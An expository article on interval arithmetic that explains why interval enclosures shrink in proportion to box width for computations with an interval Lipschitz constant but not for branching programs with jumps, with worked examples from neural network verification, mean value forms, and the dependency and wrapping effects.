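# Why interval bounds shrink with input width for Lipschitz functions but not for branching programs

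## Boxes, enclosures and the two kinds of computation

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges of numbers instead of single numbers. An engineer who knows only that a length is between 2 and 3 metres puts the interval [2, 3] into the formula and gets back an interval that is certain to contain the answer. *Interval analysis* (Alefeld and Mayer, 2000) traces the idea to Archimedes, who bounded π using the areas of polygons inside and outside a circle. *Interval Computations* (Kearfott) dates the modern subject to R. E. Moore's dissertation. Numerical analysts use interval arithmetic to track rounding errors, and program analysers use it to prove that a variable stays within its limits. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) uses it to check neural networks, including a set that steers unmanned aircraft away from collisions.

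The output interval is often wider than it needs to be. For some computations, using narrower input intervals, split from the original ones if necessary, narrows the output in proportion. Other computations have points around which the output interval doesn't narrow at all, however narrow the input interval gets.

### Arithmetic on intervals

An interval [a, b] contains every real number from a to b, including both ends, and its width is b − a. A single number x counts as the interval [x, x], with width 0. A function of several inputs needs one interval for each input, and the product of these intervals is a box, which is a rectangle for two inputs and a rectangular block for three. The width of a box is the width of its widest side, so the box with x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5] has width 4.

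Adding two intervals means collecting every sum of a number from the first and a number from the second, and the other operations work the same way. That sounds like infinitely many sums, but the endpoints are enough:

- Addition: add the lower ends and add the upper ends. [1, 2] + [3, 5] = [4, 7].
- Subtraction: the smallest difference pairs the lower end of the first interval with the upper end of the second. [2, 3] − [0, 1] = [1, 3].
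- Multiplication: compute the four products of endpoints and keep the smallest and the largest. For [−1, 2] × [3, 4] the products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result is [−4, 8].
- Monotone functions: apply the function to both ends, and swap them if the function is decreasing. max(0, x) takes [−2, 3] to [0, 3], and 1/x takes [2, 4] to [1/4, 1/2].

Division is multiplication by the reciprocal, as long as the divisor's interval does not contain zero. For a function that both rises and falls, such as the square, the bounds depend on its values at any turning points in the interval as well as at the endpoints. On [−1, 2], the square is 1 and 4 at the endpoints and 0 at its turning point, so the result is [0, 4].

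Adding or subtracting two intervals adds their widths, so the difference of two intervals of width 1 has width 2. Multiplying an interval by a constant c multiplies its width by |c|. The width of the product of two intervals X and Y is at most |X| times the width of Y plus |Y| times the width of X, where |X| is the largest absolute value in X. In *(Extended) Interval Analysis*, Brucker and Stell (2025) proved these rules in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step of an argument by machine.

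Ordinary rounding can move an interval's endpoint inward. Wang and colleagues give the example of a neuron with output [0.00000001, 0.00000002] on a machine that keeps seven decimals. The machine rounds this to [0, 0], and multiplying by a weight of 1,000 in the next layer still gives [0, 0] instead of [0.00001, 0.00002]. Outward rounding prevents such errors by always rounding lower endpoints down and upper endpoints up. This widens the interval slightly at each step but preserves the guarantee.

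### The range and the enclosure

The range of a function on a box is the set of values the function takes there. An enclosure is any interval that contains the range. The rules above give the exact range for a single operation, but often give a wider enclosure for a chain of operations.

Kearfott's example is x(x − 1) with x in [0, 1]. The rules give [0, 1] × [−1, 0] = [−1, 0]. The function in fact never goes below −1/4, so its range is [−1/4, 0]. The enclosure has width 1 and the range has width 1/4, which leaves an excess width of 3/4. (Excess width is the width of the enclosure minus the width of the range. If the range has gaps, its width still runs from the lowest value to the highest.)

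The amount of excess depends on how the formula is written. Alefeld and Mayer take x/(1 − x) on [2, 3]. Its range is [−2, −3/2], but the rules give [−3, −1], which is four times as wide. Dividing top and bottom by x gives 1/(1/x − 1), which is the same function on this interval, and the rules then give exactly [−2, −3/2]. So two formulas for the same function can produce different enclosures, even though the range is the same. Van Emden and Moa open *The Fundamental Theorems of Interval Analysis* with the statement "Expressions are not functions" and complain that the literature keeps blurring the distinction.

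In the rewritten formula, x appears only once. Walster (2001), in *Moore's Single-Use-Expression Theorem on Extended Real Intervals*, restates Moore's underlying theorem that a rational expression on ordinary real intervals gives the exact range if no variable occurs more than once and nothing divides by zero. Most nontrivial formulas can't be written without repeating variables.

### Why the enclosure never misses a value

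Let f be a function and F a rule that assigns an interval to each box. Two properties of F together let us prove that F(X) contains every value of f on a box X. F is an interval extension of f if it agrees with f on single points, so that F([x, x]) = f(x). F is inclusion isotonic if F(Y) lies in F(X) whenever the box Y lies in X.

Agreeing with f on points does not guarantee that an interval extension encloses every value of f on an interval. For example, one interval extension applies f to the two endpoints and returns the interval between the results. For f(x) = x² on [−1, 1], it returns [1, 1], which misses every value below 1. This extension fails the second definition because [0, 0] lies inside [−1, 1], but the result for [0, 0] is [0, 0], which does not lie inside [1, 1].

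With both properties in hand, the proof takes two lines:

1. Take any point x in the box X. The single-point box [x, x] lies inside X, so F([x, x]) lies inside F(X), because F is inclusion isotonic.
2. F([x, x]) is just f(x), because F is an interval extension. So f(x) lies in F(X), and since x could be any point of the box, the whole range does.

The arithmetic rules are all inclusion isotonic, and any chain of inclusion isotonic steps is too, so the argument covers every formula built from these rules. Brucker and Stell have a machine-checked version of the argument for functions of one variable.

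The terminology here is somewhat inconsistent. IEEE (2015), in a draft standard for interval arithmetic, includes containment of the range in the definition of an interval extension, so there is nothing to prove at this step. Brucker and Stell call the containment result the fundamental theorem of interval analysis, but van Emden and Moa would reserve that name for the claim that the enclosure converges to the range as the inputs narrow. The two lines above prove only containment, which makes the enclosure safe. They don't use continuity or show how tight the enclosure is.

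### Two constants with nearly the same name

A function f has Lipschitz constant L if its outputs at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points. If f has several input variables, the distance is the largest difference in any one of them, to match the width of a box. The range of f on a box is therefore at most L times as wide as the box.

This limits the range but not the enclosure. Limiting the enclosure requires an interval Lipschitz constant, a number L such that F(X) is at most L times as wide as X for every box X in the domain. This constant can differ from the ordinary Lipschitz constant even in trivial cases. Wang and colleagues describe a toy network in which one neuron computes 2x, another computes −x, and the output is their sum. The function is x, with Lipschitz constant 1. But on [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2], and on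 any other interval the enclosure is also three times as wide as the input. The smallest interval Lipschitz constant for this network is therefore 3.

The interval version of the Lipschitz condition is stronger than the ordinary one. If some inclusion isotonic extension of f has interval constant L, then f also has Lipschitz constant L, because the enclosure of the smallest box around any two points must contain both outputs. The converse does not follow from the definitions, and bounding the enclosures of a Lipschitz function takes a proof that goes through the computation step by step.

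### Networks of weighted sums and max(0, x)

A ReLU network computes in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, usually adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x). The last layer often omits the ReLU. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) starts with about the smallest possible case, max(0, 2x + 1). For x in [−1, 1], 2x + 1 lies in [−1, 3], so the output lies in [0, 3].

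A larger example from Wang and colleagues has two inputs, the distance x to an approaching aircraft and the angle y of its approach, and outputs a steering angle. With x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5], one hidden neuron computes 2x + 3y and gets [11, 27], and another computes x + y and gets [5, 11]. Both intervals are positive, so applying max(0, ·) doesn't change them. The output neuron subtracts the second from the first, which gives [11, 27] − [5, 11] = [0, 22]. Suppose the steering angle must not exceed 20. On this box the network computes x + 2y, which has range [6, 16], so the rule holds. The enclosure [0, 22] is sound, but its excess width of 12 makes it too wide to prove the rule.

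Albarghouthi treats networks as simple programs. They have no loops whose length depends on intermediate results. Even a recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word, runs for one round per word, so an analyser can lay out every operation in advance. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) accordingly analysed networks with abstract interpretation, which program analysers had long used to run code on sets of values instead of single ones.

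### Guards and joins

Ordinary programs also branch. A branching program consists of arithmetic and guards, which are the conditions it tests at branches, such as x < 5. A run on actual numbers takes one branch at a guard. If a box contains some points that satisfy the guard and some that do not, the guard is undecided on that box, and a run on the box has to take both branches.

*The Program Logic of Abstract Interpretation* (Baldan, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) defines the if-statement in a way that an interval analyser can follow directly. The analyser first restricts the box to each outcome of the guard. In an example from *A Control Flow based Static Analysis of GRAFCET using Abstract Interpretation* (2023), x starts in [1, 100] and the program adds 1, so x lies in [2, 101]; the guard x ≤ 100 then restricts this to [2, 100]. If the restricted box is empty, the program cannot take that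 branch and the analyser drops it. Otherwise, the analyser evaluates each branch on its own part of the box. Finally, it computes the join, the smallest interval that contains the results of both branches. *Interval Analysis in Industrial-Scale BMC Software Verifiers* (2024) describes the same restricting and joining in large software verification tools.

Suppose a program returns 2x if x ≤ 4 and x + 6 otherwise, and an analyser runs it on [0, 10]. The first branch gets [0, 4] and returns [0, 8]. The second gets [4, 10] (the analyser keeps the endpoint 4 so that the piece is still a closed interval) and returns [10, 16]. The join is [0, 16]. It includes 9, which no input in [0, 10] produces, because an interval cannot have a gap.

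Joining intervals can also undo a restriction entirely. In a worked example from *Understanding Formal Reasoning Failures in LLMs as Abstract Interpreters* (2025), y is a whole number that is at least 5, and a condition excludes 6. The values below 6 form the interval [5, 5], and the values above it form [7, ∞). Their join is [5, ∞), which includes 6 again.

The procedure is still sound. If one box contains another, the same containment holds for the pieces left after the cut, for their results and for the join of those results, so the whole procedure is inclusion isotonic. On a single point, only one branch survives and the result matches the program's output. The two-line proof therefore covers branching programs as well as networks.

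### The same box, two functions

Two functions on the box [−r, r] illustrate the difference between the two kinds of computation. The first is max(0, x), a single neuron. The second is a step function, which returns 0 if x < 0 and 1 otherwise.

For max(0, x), the endpoint rule gives [0, r]. For the step function, the guard is undecided, so the analysis evaluates both branches, which return 0 and 1, and joins the results into [0, 1].

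| r | Width of the box | Width of the enclosure of max(0, x) | Width of the enclosure of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 1 |

The function max(0, x) can also be written as a branching program, "return 0 if x < 0, and x otherwise". The analyser then leaves the same guard undecided on the same boxes, but the branches return [0, 0] and [0, r], whose join is still [0, r]. The undecided guard therefore does not explain by itself why the step's enclosure stays wide. The convergence theorem for Lipschitz computations accounts for the shrinking column of the table, and a separate argument about jumps, places where a function approaches different values from the two sides, accounts for the column that stays at 1. At r = 0.001 the enclosure of max(0, x) is half as wide as the box, while that of the step is 500 times as wide as the box.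 Each halving of r doubles the step's factor.

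## Proofs that enclosures shrink in proportion to the box

The step function at the end of the last section has no interval Lipschitz constant, because its enclosure can have width 1 on arbitrarily narrow boxes. A simple convergence theorem applies to any computation that has one. In *Experiments with Range Computations using Extrapolation*, Nataraj and Sondur credit the theorem to Moore's 1979 book. It is Theorem 6.1 in the textbook *Introduction to Interval Analysis* by Moore, Kearfott and Cloud, and Wang and colleagues later applied it to neural networks.

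### The theorem

Let F be an inclusion isotonic interval extension of f with interval Lipschitz constant L, and write w(X) for the width of a box X. Then:

1. The excess width of F(X) is at most L·w(X).
2. Cut each side of X into N equal parts, apply F to every small box and join the results. The excess width of the joined enclosure is at most 2L·w(X)/N.

For the first part, the range cannot have negative width, so the excess is at most the width of F(X), which is at most L·w(X).

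For the second part, we start with the lower end of the joined enclosure, which is the lower end of F(Y) for some small box Y. Since Y has width w(X)/N, F(Y) has width at most L·w(X)/N. For any point y in Y, f(y) lies in F(Y), so it is at most L·w(X)/N above that lower end. The lowest value of f on X is no higher than f(y), so the lower end of the joined enclosure is at most L·w(X)/N too low. By the same argument, the upper end is at most L·w(X)/N too high. The joined enclosure is therefore at most 2L·w(X)/N too wide.

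The factor 2 arises because the two endpoints can come from different small boxes, each with its own error. The proof uses inclusion isotonicity only to guarantee that F(Y) contains f(y). It doesn't use derivatives, so f may have any number of corners.

This is first-order convergence, meaning the excess width is at most a constant times the width of the box. Neumaier (2002), in *Taylor forms*, stresses that the same constant must hold for every box in the region, wherever its midpoint lies. A bound that holds only for boxes shrinking around one fixed point would be useless for splitting, because splitting produces boxes with different midpoints.

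The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic. On a real machine, outward rounding adds width that remains as the box narrows, so its width stops shrinking in proportion to the box once the enclosure is about as wide as the accumulated rounding error.

### Getting the constant from the operations

The theorem is only useful if F has a constant L, and we find one by following the computation. Suppose one step has constant C and the next has constant D on the intervals that the first step produces. The first step's output has width at most C·w(X), so the second's has width at most D·C·w(X). Constants therefore multiply under composition, and Brucker and Stell have a machine-checked proof of this rule.

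Steps with two operands need slightly more bookkeeping. Suppose A and B are intermediate results with constants L_A and L_B:

| Operation | Constant of the result |
|---|---|
| An input variable | 1 |
| A fixed number | 0 |
| A + B or A − B | L_A + L_B |
| c·A for a fixed number c | \|c\|·L_A |
| A·B | \|A\|·L_B + \|B\|·L_A |
| 1/A, where A stays at least m > 0 away from zero | L_A/m² |
| max(0, A) or \|A\| | L_A |
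| √A, where A stays above m > 0 | L_A/(2√m) |

In the row for products, |A| and |B| are the largest absolute values in the intermediate intervals computed for the whole domain. Inclusion isotonicity keeps the intermediate intervals for a small box inside those for the whole domain, so the same |A| and |B| work for every box. A finite chain of these operations on a bounded domain therefore has a finite constant, as long as no step divides by or takes the square root of an interval containing zero.

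The steering network of Wang and colleagues has two hidden neurons. One computes 2x + 3y, with constant 2 + 3 = 5, and the other computes x + y, with constant 1 + 1 = 2. Applying max(0, ·) does not change either constant. The output is the difference of the two neurons, so the network has constant 5 + 2 = 7. The box with x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5] has width 4, so the theorem bounds the enclosure's width by 7 × 4 = 28. The actual enclosure was [0, 22], which has width 22.

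That enclosure was too wide to prove that the steering angle stays at or below 20. Cutting both sides of the box in half gives four smaller boxes, whose enclosures have upper ends 14, 15, 18 and 19, all within the limit.

The join of the four enclosures is [3, 19]. The range is [6, 16], so the excess width has fallen from 12 to 6, as first-order convergence predicts for boxes half as wide.

Four boxes were enough, but a proof from the theorem alone would have needed more. The highest true value is 16, which is 4 below the limit. Each end of the joined enclosure is off by at most 7·4/N, and this drops to 4 only at N = 7, or 49 boxes. Constants from the table are safe but often larger than necessary, and they can become very large in a deep network, where the sizes of the weights multiply from layer to layer.

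### Splitting x(1 − x)

The function f(x) = x(1 − x), which is Kearfott's example from the last section with the sign flipped, has range [0, 0.25] on [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] × [0, 1] = [0, 1], an excess of 0.75. *Introduction to Interval Analysis* (Caprani, Madsen and Nielsen, 2002) uses the same function on [0, 0.5], where the range is still [0, 0.25] and the enclosure is [0, 0.5].

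On any interval [a, b] inside [0, 1], the rules give [a(1 − b), b(1 − a)]. The width of this is b − a, exactly the width of the input, so the smallest interval Lipschitz constant is 1. (The table of operations gives 2.) Cutting [0, 1] into N pieces and joining the results gives:

| N | Joined enclosure | Excess width | Bound 2L·w(X)/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 1] | 0.75 | 2 |
| 2 | [0, 0.5] | 0.25 | 1 |
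| 4 | [0, 0.375] | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 8 | [0, 0.3125] | 0.0625 | 0.25 |

For even N the excess is exactly 1/(2N). The two pieces that meet at x = 1/2 have the highest upper end. The left one, [1/2 − 1/N, 1/2], has upper end 1/2 · (1/2 + 1/N) = 1/4 + 1/(2N). The lower end of the join is always 0, the true minimum, so all of the error is in the upper end.

Writing the function as x − x² instead changes the constant but not the rate. For even N, the upper end of the joined enclosure is 1/N too high, because of the piece just to the right of 1/2, and the lower end is 1/N too low, because of the last piece. The total excess is 2/N, four times as much as before. The factor 2 in the theorem allows for this case, where the two ends come from different pieces.

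Nataraj and Sondur measured the same halving on more complicated functions. For 1/x + x on [1.9, 2.1], the excess was 0.050 with 2 pieces, 0.025 with 4 and 0.000394 with 256. The table of operations gives a constant of about 1.28 for this function, so the theorem's bound at 256 pieces is about 0.002, five times the measured excess. For (x + 2)/√x on [1, 3], the excess fell from 0.88 with 4 pieces to 0.00333 with 1,024, and the ratio of the excess before and after each doubling settled at 2.000.

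They then used this regularity to extrapolate, estimating the limits of the endpoints as N grows. The estimates were far more accurate, but the resulting interval was not guaranteed to contain the range. Extrapolation also failed on some functions, including 1 − 5x + x³/3 on [2, 3], and Nataraj and Sondur did not know why. The reason is probably that this function reaches its minimum at √5, which is never on the edge of a piece. The distance from √5 to the nearest edge changes irregularly as N doubles, and so does the smaller part of the error. In contrast, (x + 2)/√x reaches its minimum at 2, which is an edge for every even N. The theorem applies to both functions because it only gives an upper bound on the excess, which need not follow a regular pattern below that bound.

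### When splitting never finishes

A program can check a property without cutting every side of the box into equal parts. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) describes the usual loop for proving that an output is never negative. The program computes an enclosure of the output over a box. If the lower end is at least 0, the property holds there and the program drops the box. If the upper end is below 0, every point of the box is a counterexample. Otherwise the program cuts the box in two and adds both halves to the list of boxes to check.

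The theorem explains why this works when there is a margin. Proving that x(1 − x) is at most 0.26 requires shrinking the excess in the upper bound to 0.01, which 50 equal pieces achieve. No number of pieces can prove that x(1 − x) is at most 0.25, even though this is true, because the joined upper end is always greater than 0.25.

Boetius and colleagues call the loop complete when it uses interval arithmetic and bisection, meaning that it reaches a proof or a counterexample in finite time for any network. This seems too strong without a condition on the margin. Consider a network that computes max(0, x) − x on [0, 1]. Its output is always 0, so it is never negative. On any piece [a, b], interval arithmetic gives [a − b, b − a], whose lower end is negative for every piece of positive width, so the loop keeps cutting forever. The convergence theorem supports the narrower claim that the loop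 finishes whenever the worst value is strictly within the limit.

### The condition is on F, not on f

The theorem requires more than a Lipschitz function, because a single operation whose enclosures do not shrink in proportion to its inputs can keep the whole function's enclosures from shrinking in proportion to the box.

Consider √|x − x|. This is 0 for every x, so f is constant and has Lipschitz constant 0. No function is better behaved. But on an interval of width w, the rules give:

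1. X − X = [−w, w], because interval subtraction ignores the fact that both operands are the same x.
2. |[−w, w]| = [0, w].
3. √[0, w] = [0, √w].

The excess width is √w, so making the interval four times narrower only halves the excess. The ratio of enclosure width to input width is 1/√w, which grows without limit as w approaches 0. So F has no interval Lipschitz constant, even though it is inclusion isotonic, agrees with f on single points and involves no jump.

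Reducing the excess to 0.001 on [0, 1] requires splitting the interval into 500 pieces for x(1 − x) and a million for √|x − x|.

The square root causes the problem because its graph is vertical at zero. The subtraction produces an interval that reaches zero, and the square root then turns that interval's small width into a much larger one. Neumaier excludes such near-singular cases, such as the square root of [h, 3h] for small h, when he says that plain interval evaluation has first-order convergence. *An Auto-validating Rejection Sampler* avoids the problem by requiring every sub-expression of the formula to be Lipschitz. Under that condition, the enclosure tightens linearly as the pieces get smaller.

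This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The function √x has no Lipschitz constant near zero, but its enclosure on its own has no excess because the endpoint rule is exact for a single monotone function. The problem arises when a steep operation is applied to an interval that is already wider than the true range.

### What the Isabelle proof covers

The March 2026 version of Brucker and Stell's Isabelle document contains a machine-checked form of the splitting theorem for real functions of one variable. In their final lemma, F is an inclusion isotonic interval extension of f, f is Lipschitz on X, and F has interval Lipschitz constant C on the N equal pieces of X. The excess width after splitting is then at most 2·(C·w(X)/N), the same bound as above.

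A companion lemma keeps the hypothesis about f and drops the one about F. Its bound has the same form, 2·(L·w(X)/N), but L is only shown to exist for each fixed N, so it can grow with N. The lemma therefore doesn't contradict the square-root example.

In their proof, Brucker and Stell take L to be the width of the widest enclosure divided by the width of the narrowest piece, so L can grow with N. Every piece has width w(X)/N, so L·w(X)/N is the width of the widest enclosure, and the bound is twice that width. For √|x − x| on [0, 1], L is √N and the bound is 2/√N.

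A more extreme F shows that the companion lemma does not even imply convergence. Let f be 0 everywhere, and let F return [0, 0] for a single point and [0, 1] for every wider interval. This F is inclusion isotonic and agrees with f on points. Its excess width is 1 however many pieces X is split into, yet the lemma still holds with L = N/w(X). Brucker and Stell summarise their main result as convergence of interval splitting "for Lipschitz-continuous inclusion isotone functions", which is correct if the Lipschitz condition applies to F.

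The document includes a prose statement of the textbook result that the ordinary rules give a Lipschitz F for any rational function on a domain where they are defined. The lemma directly below it is weaker, because it assumes that the enclosure is at most L times as wide as the input. Someone who wants a machine-checked bound for a particular formula therefore has to establish C for that formula, for instance with the composition rule.

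### The mean value form

First-order convergence is the normal rate for the plain rules. For smooth functions a different enclosure does better. The mean value theorem of calculus says that for any two points c and x, f(x) = f(c) + f′(ξ)(x − c) for some ξ between them. Fix c as the midpoint of X. The point ξ is unknown, but it lies in X, so f′(ξ) lies in any enclosure F′(X) of the derivative. Every value of f on X therefore lies in

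f(c) + F′(X)·(X − c).

This is the mean value form. With several inputs, it has one such product for each partial derivative. *Effective Subdivision Algorithm for Isolating Zeros of Real Systems of Equations* (2019) gives its interval Lipschitz constant as the sum of the largest absolute values of the enclosures of the partial derivatives. So the mean value form converges at least as fast as the first-order theorem requires.

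For one variable, the proof that the mean value form converges faster is short. Let F′(X) = [m, M] and let w be the width of X. Assume that M is at least as large as m in absolute value (if not, work with −f). The interval X − c is [−w/2, w/2], so the mean value form has width M·w.

- If m is positive, f rises by at least m·w across X. The range is at least that wide, so the excess is at most (M − m)·w.
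- If m is zero or negative, M is at most M − m. The whole enclosure then has width at most (M − m)·w, and so does the excess.

Either way, the excess width is at most the width of X times the width of F′(X). If F′ has an interval Lipschitz constant β, this is at most β·w², where w is the width of X. Halving the width of X then divides the bound by four. *On the Evaluation of Rational Functions in Interval Arithmetic* (Alefeld and Rokne, 1981) states this second-order convergence under the same condition on the width of F′(X).

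The derivative of f(x) = x(1 − x) is 1 − 2x, which lies in [0, 0.5] on the box [0.25, 0.5]. The midpoint is 0.375 and f(0.375) = 0.234375, so the mean value form gives 0.234375 + [0, 0.5]·[−0.125, 0.125] = [0.171875, 0.296875]. The true range is [0.1875, 0.25], so the enclosure has an excess width of 0.0625. On [0.375, 0.5], which is half as wide, the excess is 0.015625, a quarter as much. Evaluating x(1 − x) directly in interval arithmetic gives excesses of 0.1875 and 0.109375 on these two boxes.

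Splitting all of [0, 1] shows the same pattern:

| N | Excess, plain rules | Excess, mean value form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 8 | 0.0625 | 0.015625 |
| 16 | 0.03125 | 0.00390625 |

### Centred forms and how to write them

The mean value form is one of the centred forms, which expand f around a point c. Moore described the general version as f(c) + t(X − c), where t(y) = f(c + y) − f(c), and conjectured that it always has second-order convergence. Alefeld and Rokne show that whether it does depends on how one writes t.

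Their example is (1 + x)/(2 + x) on [−r, r] with c = 0. Writing t(y) as (1 + y)/(2 + y) − 1/2 gives the same enclosure as plain interval evaluation, with an excess width of 4r/(4 − r²), or roughly r. Simplifying t(y) to y/(2(2 + y)), which has y as an explicit factor, reduces the excess to r²/(4 − r²), or roughly r²/4. At r = 0.1, the excess is 0.1003 for the first version and 0.0025 for the second. Hansen proved the conjecture for forms in which x − c is factored out, as in the second version.

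A slope is another way to get that factor. It replaces the derivative with an expression s(c, x) that satisfies f(x) = f(c) + s(c, x)(x − c). For x(1 − x) the slope is 1 − c − x. Because c is fixed, the slope's enclosure is half as wide as the derivative's. On [0.25, 0.5] this cuts the excess from 0.0625 to 0.03125.

Neumaier (2015), in *Improving interval enclosures*, goes further by using two centres, one for the lower bound and one for the upper. On [0.25, 0.5], where x(1 − x) is increasing, the natural choices are the two endpoints. Expanding around 0.25 gives a lower bound of 0.1875 and expanding around 0.5 gives an upper bound of 0.25, so the enclosure equals the exact range. He estimates that the method typically takes about six times as much computation as a plain interval evaluation.

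### What the faster rate buys

Second-order convergence describes how bounds behave on narrow boxes. Neumaier warns that a centred form can give looser bounds than the plain rules on wide ones. For x(1 − x) on [0, 2], the plain rules give [−2, 2] and the mean value form gives [−3, 3]. Both intervals contain the range, so a program can compute both and intersect them.

The faster rate matters most near a maximum or minimum. Suppose a program is searching for the point where x(1 − x) is highest and has already computed the value 0.25 at x = 1/2. It can discard any piece whose upper bound is below 0.25. The plain rules leave 20 pieces out of 200, and 200 out of 20,000. The mean value form leaves two in both cases, the ones on either side of 1/2.

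This pile-up of small boxes is called the cluster effect, and Neumaier credits Kearfott and Du with explaining it. With a second-order method, the number of leftover boxes no longer depends much on their size, but it still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the effect does not disappear in general.

Second-order convergence also does not make the enclosure accurate relative to the range. On [1/2 − r, 1/2 + r], the range of x(1 − x) has width r² and the mean value form has width 4r². The enclosure is four times too wide at every r, because the range also shrinks quadratically around a maximum. The plain rules give a much wider enclosure, 2/r times as wide as the range.

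### ReLU kinks

The second-order proof requires the width of F′(X) to shrink with the box, but this fails for a ReLU network. The derivative of max(0, x) is a step function that is 0 for negative x, 1 for positive x, and undefined at 0. Any interval with 0 in its interior contains both negative and positive points, so F′(X) has to include [0, 1], and its width is at least 1 however narrow the interval is.

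The mean value theorem does not apply to f(x) = max(0, x) across its kink at 0, but the average slope between any two points still lies in [0, 1], so f(c) + [0, 1]·(X − c) is a valid enclosure. On [−r, r] with c = 0, this gives [−r, r], while the true range is [0, r]. The excess is r, half the width of the box, for every r, so convergence is first-order. The plain endpoint rule is tighter here because it gives [0, r] exactly.

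Away from the kinks, the mean value form can give the exact range. The steering network computes x + 2y on its whole input box, so its partial derivatives there are 1 and 2. Its output at the midpoint (5, 3) is 11, so the mean value form gives the exact range, 11 + [−1, 1] + 2·[−2, 2] = [6, 16]. This proves, without splitting the box, that the output stays within the limit of 20. On a box where a neuron's input can have either sign, the guarantee is only first order.

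## Dependency and wrapping: why the constant can be large

First-order convergence means that the excess width is at most a constant times the width of the box, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. If the interval Lipschitz constant is 3, a few cuts in the input often tighten the bounds enough, but if it is 1,000, a box of width 0.001 can still have an enclosure of width 1. On that box alone, the bounds are indistinguishable from those of a step function.

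Two mechanisms increase the constant. The dependency problem arises because interval arithmetic treats repeated occurrences of one variable as independent. The wrapping effect arises when a computation turns a box into another shape and the analysis must enclose that shape in a new box at every step.

### Repeated variables

In the square-root example, x − x had an enclosure of width 2w on an interval of width w. Adding n copies of x − x gives an enclosure of width 2nw, so the constant grows with the number of times x appears.

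The repetition can be harder to spot. Neumaier gives the expression 1/(1 + x) + 1/(1 − x) − 2/(1 − x²), which is zero wherever it is defined. On [−0.1, 0.1], interval arithmetic gives about [−0.20, 0.22], roughly twice as wide as the box, because the widths of the three terms add even though their values cancel.

*Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) adds 1 + x + 2y to 1 − x − 2y + z, with all three variables in [−1, 1]. The sum is 2 + z, which ranges over [1, 3]. Interval arithmetic gives [−2, 4] + [−3, 5] = [−5, 9], which is seven times as wide as the true range.

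Affine arithmetic avoids this by storing each quantity as a formula, c + γ₁ε₁ + γ₂ε₂ + …, where every ε is an unknown number in [−1, 1]. Quantities that depend on the same input share the same ε, so the shared parts can cancel. For example, subtracting a quantity from itself gives exactly 0, as Rump and Kashiwagi point out in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*.

Affine arithmetic adds an error term to each product, because the product of two such formulas is no longer linear. For example, 2 + ε has range [1, 3], and affine arithmetic squares it to 4 + 4ε + ε′, with range [−1, 9]. Plain interval arithmetic gives [1, 9]. If a program then divides by the square, the affine version fails because its range contains zero. Rump and Kashiwagi therefore carry the plain interval alongside the formula, so their bounds are never wider than those of plain interval arithmetic.

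### A square turned by 45 degrees

A rotation by 45 degrees sends the point (x, y) to

x′ = (x − y)/√2, y′ = (x + y)/√2.

Each variable occurs once in each formula, so interval arithmetic gives the exact ranges of x′ and y′. With x and y both in [−1, 1], each range is [−√2, √2]. The true image, however, is a square standing on one corner, and the box formed by these ranges is the upright square around it, with twice the area. The extra area is four corner triangles that no input maps into.

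The second rotation starts from that larger box, so it turns the corner triangles too. Interval arithmetic then encloses the result in another upright square. Each step multiplies the width of the enclosure by √2, while the true set rotates without growing.

| Steps | Width of the true set | Width of the enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 20 | 2 | 2,048 |

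After twenty steps, the square has made two and a half full turns and covers its original position, but the enclosure is 1,024 times too wide.

Neumaier classes wrapping as a special form of dependence, in which the repetition of a variable comes from a long chain of steps. Substituting the first step into the second gives x″ = (x − y)/2 − (x + y)/2, which simplifies to −y. The x that should cancel appears once inside x′ and once inside y′, but the box around the first image does not preserve the connection between them. Rewriting the formula for a single step, which can help with ordinary dependency, does nothing here because both formulas were already exact.

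The convergence theorem still holds. The 20-step rotation has interval Lipschitz constant 1,024, so halving the box's width halves the excess. Cutting each side of a square of width w into N parts leaves an excess of 1,023·w/N. With N = 1,024, or 1,048,576 boxes, the joined enclosure is still about twice as wide as the true set. Reducing the excess to 1% of the true width takes N = 102,300, or more than ten billion boxes.

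Smaller rotations widen the bounds more over a full turn. Neumaier gives the growth per step as cos α + sin α for a rotation by an angle α of up to 90 degrees.

| Angle per step | Steps in a full turn | Growth per step | Growth per full turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 8 | 1.414 | 16 |
| 10° | 36 | 1.158 | 199 |
| 1° | 360 | 1.017 | 480 |

As the angle shrinks, the growth per turn approaches e^(2π), about 535. A program that simulates a planet or a pendulum with a differential equation takes many small steps of this kind. Shortening the time step to gain accuracy may therefore widen the bounds, an effect that Krukowski and colleagues also describe.

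### Widths follow the absolute values

The rotation is a special case of a step that sends a vector x to Ax + b, where A is a matrix and b is a fixed vector. Each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones plus a constant, so its width is the sum of the old widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. If w is the vector of old widths, the vector of new widths is |A|w, where |A| is A with each entry replaced by its absolute value.

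After n steps the enclosure has widths |A|ⁿw. Multiplying the matrices first and then taking a single interval step gives |Aⁿ|w, the exact widths of the true set. For the 45-degree rotation, A²⁰ = −I, so |A²⁰| is the identity and the widths don't change. Every entry of |A|²⁰ is 512, so if the two initial widths are equal, taking the 20 steps separately multiplies each by 512 + 512 = 1,024.

The excess therefore comes from mixed signs. If A has no negative entries, |A|ⁿ = |Aⁿ| and there is no wrapping.

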